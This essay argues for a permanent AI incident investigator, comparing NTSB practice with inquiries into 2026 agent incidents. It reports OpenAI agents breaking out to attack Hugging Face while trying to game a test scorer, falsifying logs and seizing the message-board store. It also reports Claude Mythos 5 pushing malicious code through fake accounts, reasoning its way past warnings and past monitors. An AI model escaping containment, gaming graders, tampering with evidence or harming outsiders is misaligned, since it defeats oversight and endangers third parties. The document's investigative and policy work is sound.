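The board can only recommend changes. The transportation secretary must answer each recommendation addressed to the department within 90 days, and the board publishes the answer and grades it as acceptable or unacceptable. The public can therefore see when the department refuses a recommendation, but the department can still delay. In 1996, vapour in a fuel tank exploded and destroyed TWA Flight 800, killing 230 people. Five months later, the board recommended making such vapour less flammable, but the FAA did not require this until 2008.

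### Airworthiness directives

The FAA makes a lesson binding through an airworthiness directive. It can issue one when it finds an unsafe condition in a product and that condition is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. The directive names the affected models, describes the danger, and states what owners must do and by when. Flying an aircraft that does not comply is illegal, and each flight is a separate violation. An owner can propose a different fix if it is equally safe.

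The FAA normally invites comments on a directive before issuing it, but it can skip this step in an emergency. It grounded about 171 aircraft the day after the Alaska accident, before anyone knew the cause. Each aircraft could fly again after an inspection. Airlines soon found loose hardware on other aircraft.

No AI authority has an equivalent power over the whole industry. The European Commission can order one provider to fix or withdraw a model, but other providers do not automatically have to act on the lesson. A similar directive for AI would also need to apply to something other than a design, because two developers' models do not share one as two 737s do. It could apply to a practice that developers may well share, such as testing agents without live monitoring.

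### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026, eight days after disclosing its role in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders study its agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found during six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, from the research nonprofit Redwood Research, was a contractor for METR.

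| | NTSB inquiry | METR's inquiry at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The board, under federal law | OpenAI, by agreement |
| Who sets the scope | The board | Both sides agreed seven questions; OpenAI chose the dates |
| Evidence | Whatever the board demands | Whatever OpenAI supplied, often on request |
| The company's part | Supplies facts; no vote on the cause | Supplied facts, commented on drafts and could redact them |
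| Time | Usually one to two years | Six days on site, spread over less than three weeks |

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, which greatly improved their work. At first they had about 285 transcripts (records of an agent's reasoning and actions), which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the third visit they had about 1,300, covering nearly every agent that had used the unauthorised message board. They learned only then that a word they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was one agent's name. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

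The investigators could not run the main model behind the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The agreement also excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well it responded. A similar limit in the Alaska case would have allowed an inquiry into the panel but not the factory. The investigators of the AI attack could therefore establish much of what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

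OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. It limited the published report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the investigators' private report to the company contained more than 100. According to the published report, the redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted.

METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. Unlike NTSB investigators, who don't need airlines to invite them, METR depends on future invitations from AI companies, and this was probably a stronger source of pressure than the free use. Wijk and colleagues admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from bringing in outsiders affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

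### Using AI to read the records

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If they averaged two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 65 years to read all 1,300. The investigators instead relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack. These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis.

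The AI analysts made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and a third described a plainly malicious act too charitably. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) treats this dependence on AI as a basic paradox of such inquiries. Investigators could reduce the problem by having an unrelated model read the same records, and by checking a random sample by hand to measure how often each model was wrong. To avoid sending one company's secrets to another, they could run a model with published weights on the developer's own computers.

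The agents had also interfered with the evidence. Around 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, all in small tests that were easy to spot. By 19 July agents had gained control of the system that stored the message board, and OpenAI copied the board's contents the next day. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the copy in any important way, but could not rule it out. In October METR argued that developers should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure. Agents should not be able to edit their logs, just as pilots cannot edit a flight recorder.

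### What the two reports concluded

Wijk and colleagues report that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and were trying to get the automated scorer to pass them anyway. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

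OpenAI's own report, published the same day, names looking up solutions online as a main cause, though it also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scorer. The difference in emphasis affects the remedy, because hiding the answers more carefully would do little about agents that already had them and were trying to satisfy an imagined examiner.

OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This strongly suggests that hopeless tasks contributed, but it does not show how much. Agents with hard tasks also worked longer, which gave them more time to find the board. OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving agents solvable and unsolvable tasks with the same time limit.

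OpenAI was fairly frank about its failures. It already used automated monitors to read models' reasoning in many training runs, but did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That claim deserves some caution because OpenAI already knew about the attack when it improved its monitoring, and staff had let the test continue after an earlier alert. METR could not check the claim under the agreed scope.

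OpenAI has since changed its rules so that staff must pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These rules bind only OpenAI. If a regulator could issue directives, it might turn the findings into orders for every developer, as in these illustrations:

| Finding | Possible order | How an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors did not cover the tests | Run no test of highly capable agents without live monitoring | Compare the list of tests with the monitoring records |
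| Agents persisted with hopeless tasks | Let agents report a broken task, and give credit when they are right | Insert some impossible tasks |
| Agents that should have been isolated shared a service | Give each agent its own copy, with no outside connection | Try to pass a message between two agents |
| Leaders who handled the July outage did not know of earlier warnings | Have a named official review all warnings before a restart | Read the signed review |

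The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reports that six research groups later found the agents had used at least ten more undisclosed sites to pass messages. The METR agreement had excluded the question of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

### Replaying a failure

Air accident investigators sometimes reconstruct an accident in a simulator. In 2009, birds disabled both engines of a US Airways jet, and its captain landed on the Hudson River. Test pilots using a simulator later showed that the aircraft could have reached a runway if the crew had turned back immediately, but not after a 35-second delay to allow for the time a real crew needs to understand what has happened. Investigators of AI failures can go further because they can run the model that failed and change one condition at a time.

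AISI, the British institute, did this after its own accident. AISI's *Incident Report* says that its security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July during a routine test of hacking ability. The test gave models live internet access and switched off some safety filters. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says this caused no real-world harm.

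Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. If it attacked because of an honest mistake, clearer information should have stopped it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding to the model's summary of its earlier work up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be harmful and outside its task.

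After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that it would be. But even with all 16, it went on to attack in every run the researchers observed. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

The honest-mistake explanation therefore looks weak. The researchers also asked the model whether the maintainer was real and checked its answers for 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training the model with rewards for finishing tasks may have caused it, but they didn't have enough information about the training to test that.

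This finding also weakens one of the remedies in OpenAI's report, which is to have a monitor read the model's reasoning. The monitor may not flag misbehaviour if the reasoning includes an excuse for it, even a bad one. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic studied a similar failure in its own tests and thought its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour for this reason.

The researchers then built 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the problem was more widespread. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rates were 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and at most 1% for the other four models. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated.

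Newer Claude models did much better, but they also recognised the purpose of the test more often. Anthropic ran its own assessment in parallel and shared findings with AISI. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether better training or awareness of the test explained the improvement. AISI's caution seems right, since its experiment could not separate the two explanations.

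AISI was also investigating a test that it had designed and run. This study covered the model's conduct, and AISI dealt with its own security separately. It is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review, which partly addresses the concern about AISI investigating its own test. Replaying a failure also requires keeping the evidence. A law should require developers to preserve the model, its instructions, its tools and its logs after a serious failure, and to let investigators run the model in isolation.

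### Finding all the failures

Investigators can only replay the failures they know about. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained access to outsiders' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had left out some transcripts and that staff found a fourth case only while assembling records for METR. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

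The wider scan found all four known cases, which is reassuring but not conclusive, because a scan that catches only 47% of such cases would still have a 5% chance of finding all four (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). A better check would be to plant a few hundred realistic examples in the records and count how many the scan finds.

METR's terms for this inquiry are also much better than those it had at OpenAI. Anthropic agreed to give METR an initial eight weeks and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and to let its employees share confidential information. But the terms still depended on Anthropic's consent.

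### From many reports to general knowledge

To find out which causes of failure recur, analysts need to describe many failures in the same terms, because a single inquiry explains only one. Aviation, for example, uses the category "controlled flight into terrain" for crashes in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. By grouping these crashes, analysts found that they shared causes other than pilot carelessness and that warning equipment could prevent many of them. The crash of TWA Flight 514 near Washington led the FAA to require such equipment on airliners.

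AI researchers have only begun to agree on categories for incidents. METR (2026) rates agent incidents on two scales, one for how far an agent knowingly exceeded its user's limits and the other for how much it tried to hide. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes warning levels from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental compromise of control). A database would benefit from recording both, since METR's scales describe the agent's conduct and the warning levels describe the state of danger.

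The database should also record causes. Investigators can list the conditions that preceded a failure and ask, for each one, whether the failure would have happened without it. The OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases all occurred in hacking tests with some safeguards switched off, but the agents reached the internet in different ways. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, Anthropic's had access because of a configuration mistake, and AISI's were deliberately given access. A database that recorded only "unauthorised access by an agent" would hide these differences, and a rule based on it might address the wrong cause.

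Analysts also need to know how many tests took place under each condition and how many of them went wrong, not just the number of failures. If most hacking tests run with safeguards off, for example, most failures would occur under that condition even if it contributed nothing. The public AI Incident Database relies largely on news reports, so it is a useful source of examples but a poor guide to how common a failure is.

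California will publish yearly summaries of critical safety incidents from January 2027. Developers will probably learn little from the first one, because it must combine the reports and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. If the state received three reports, the summary might contain little more than that number. NASA's pilot reports are more useful because readers can see individual accounts with the names removed. California could come closer to that by listing the causes and remedies found in each inquiry without identifying the company.

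Countries also need a way to share what they learn. Under an international aviation treaty, the state where an accident happens normally leads the inquiry. The states that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each send a representative. When Ethiopia investigated the second 737 MAX crash, the NTSB took part and publicly disputed some of the findings, so readers could weigh both views. Nothing similar covers AI. A treaty would have to decide which country leads when an American company's agents take over a German website. The developer's country would usually be the practical choice because the records are there, provided that the victim's country could send its own investigator.

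### A permanent investigation body

Events in 2026 led to several calls for an investigator with legal powers. In an open letter on 31 July, *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), Public Citizen asked Congress to open an inquiry and consider independent oversight. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reports that Senator Josh Hawley later gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. Congress can compel evidence, but its members are rarely experts and often want someone to blame. Hawley called the decision to keep testing reckless at the start of his inquiry, whereas an NTSB investigator would avoid making that judgment before seeing the evidence.

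Two policy experts, Arnold and Llerena, propose a permanent federal body instead. In remarks quoted by Common Dreams, they say that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate, and that everyone who has examined the attack did so with OpenAI's consent. The proposed body could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR.

METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on 30 September. According to METR's summary, it covered the attack, similar patterns across the industry and ways to anticipate future incidents. METR has also said that investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour, The Decoder reports. For a deeper inquiry, they would retrain models without parts of the data to see which parts had caused the behaviour.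 At OpenAI, METR got most of the transcripts and the interviews but could not run the main model or study its training. METR would probably receive some of the work that a new body commissioned, but its list of what investigators need is reasonable, and the AISI study shows how much they can learn by running the model.

A government body might struggle to find enough staff, but an AI investigator could work with a small permanent team if it followed the NTSB's model. The NTSB manages with about 400 employees because it borrows engineers from the parties to each investigation, while keeping control of the analysis. Computing would be a larger expense than it is in aviation. Thirty inquiries a year at $400,000 each would cost $12 million, more than the federal AI testing center's $10 million budget. A levy on developers could cover the cost, so that investigators would not have to accept free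 computing credits from the company they were investigating.

Secrecy is a more serious concern, because the records may contain valuable training methods and attacks that still work. The NTSB already handles trade secrets, and the law lets it publish them when safety requires it, after hearing the company's objections. Unlike in METR's arrangement, the investigator would make the final decision on redactions, not the company. The investigator could delay publishing details of an attack until everyone at risk had fixed the weakness.

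Without a settled theory of why AI systems fail, inquiries are limited in what they can conclude. Investigators may be unable to explain why a model persists with a hopeless task, but they can still find out who saw a warning and why nobody stopped the test. Many air accident findings also concern how organisations acted.

Jurisdiction is harder to resolve. A federal body could compel the leading American developers to cooperate but not a Chinese one, and a state body would have even less reach. A federal body would still cover most of the companies involved in the known cases of 2026. It would have to be separate from the federal center that tests models, since an inquiry might find that the center had missed something.

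Even with all these powers, investigators would first need to hear about a failure. Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, and Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, point out that no independent institution would have discovered the July incidents if the companies had kept quiet (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026). Investigators would therefore depend on reporting duties and whistleblowers. They should also have the power to inspect a random sample of agents' logs, even when nobody has reported a failure.
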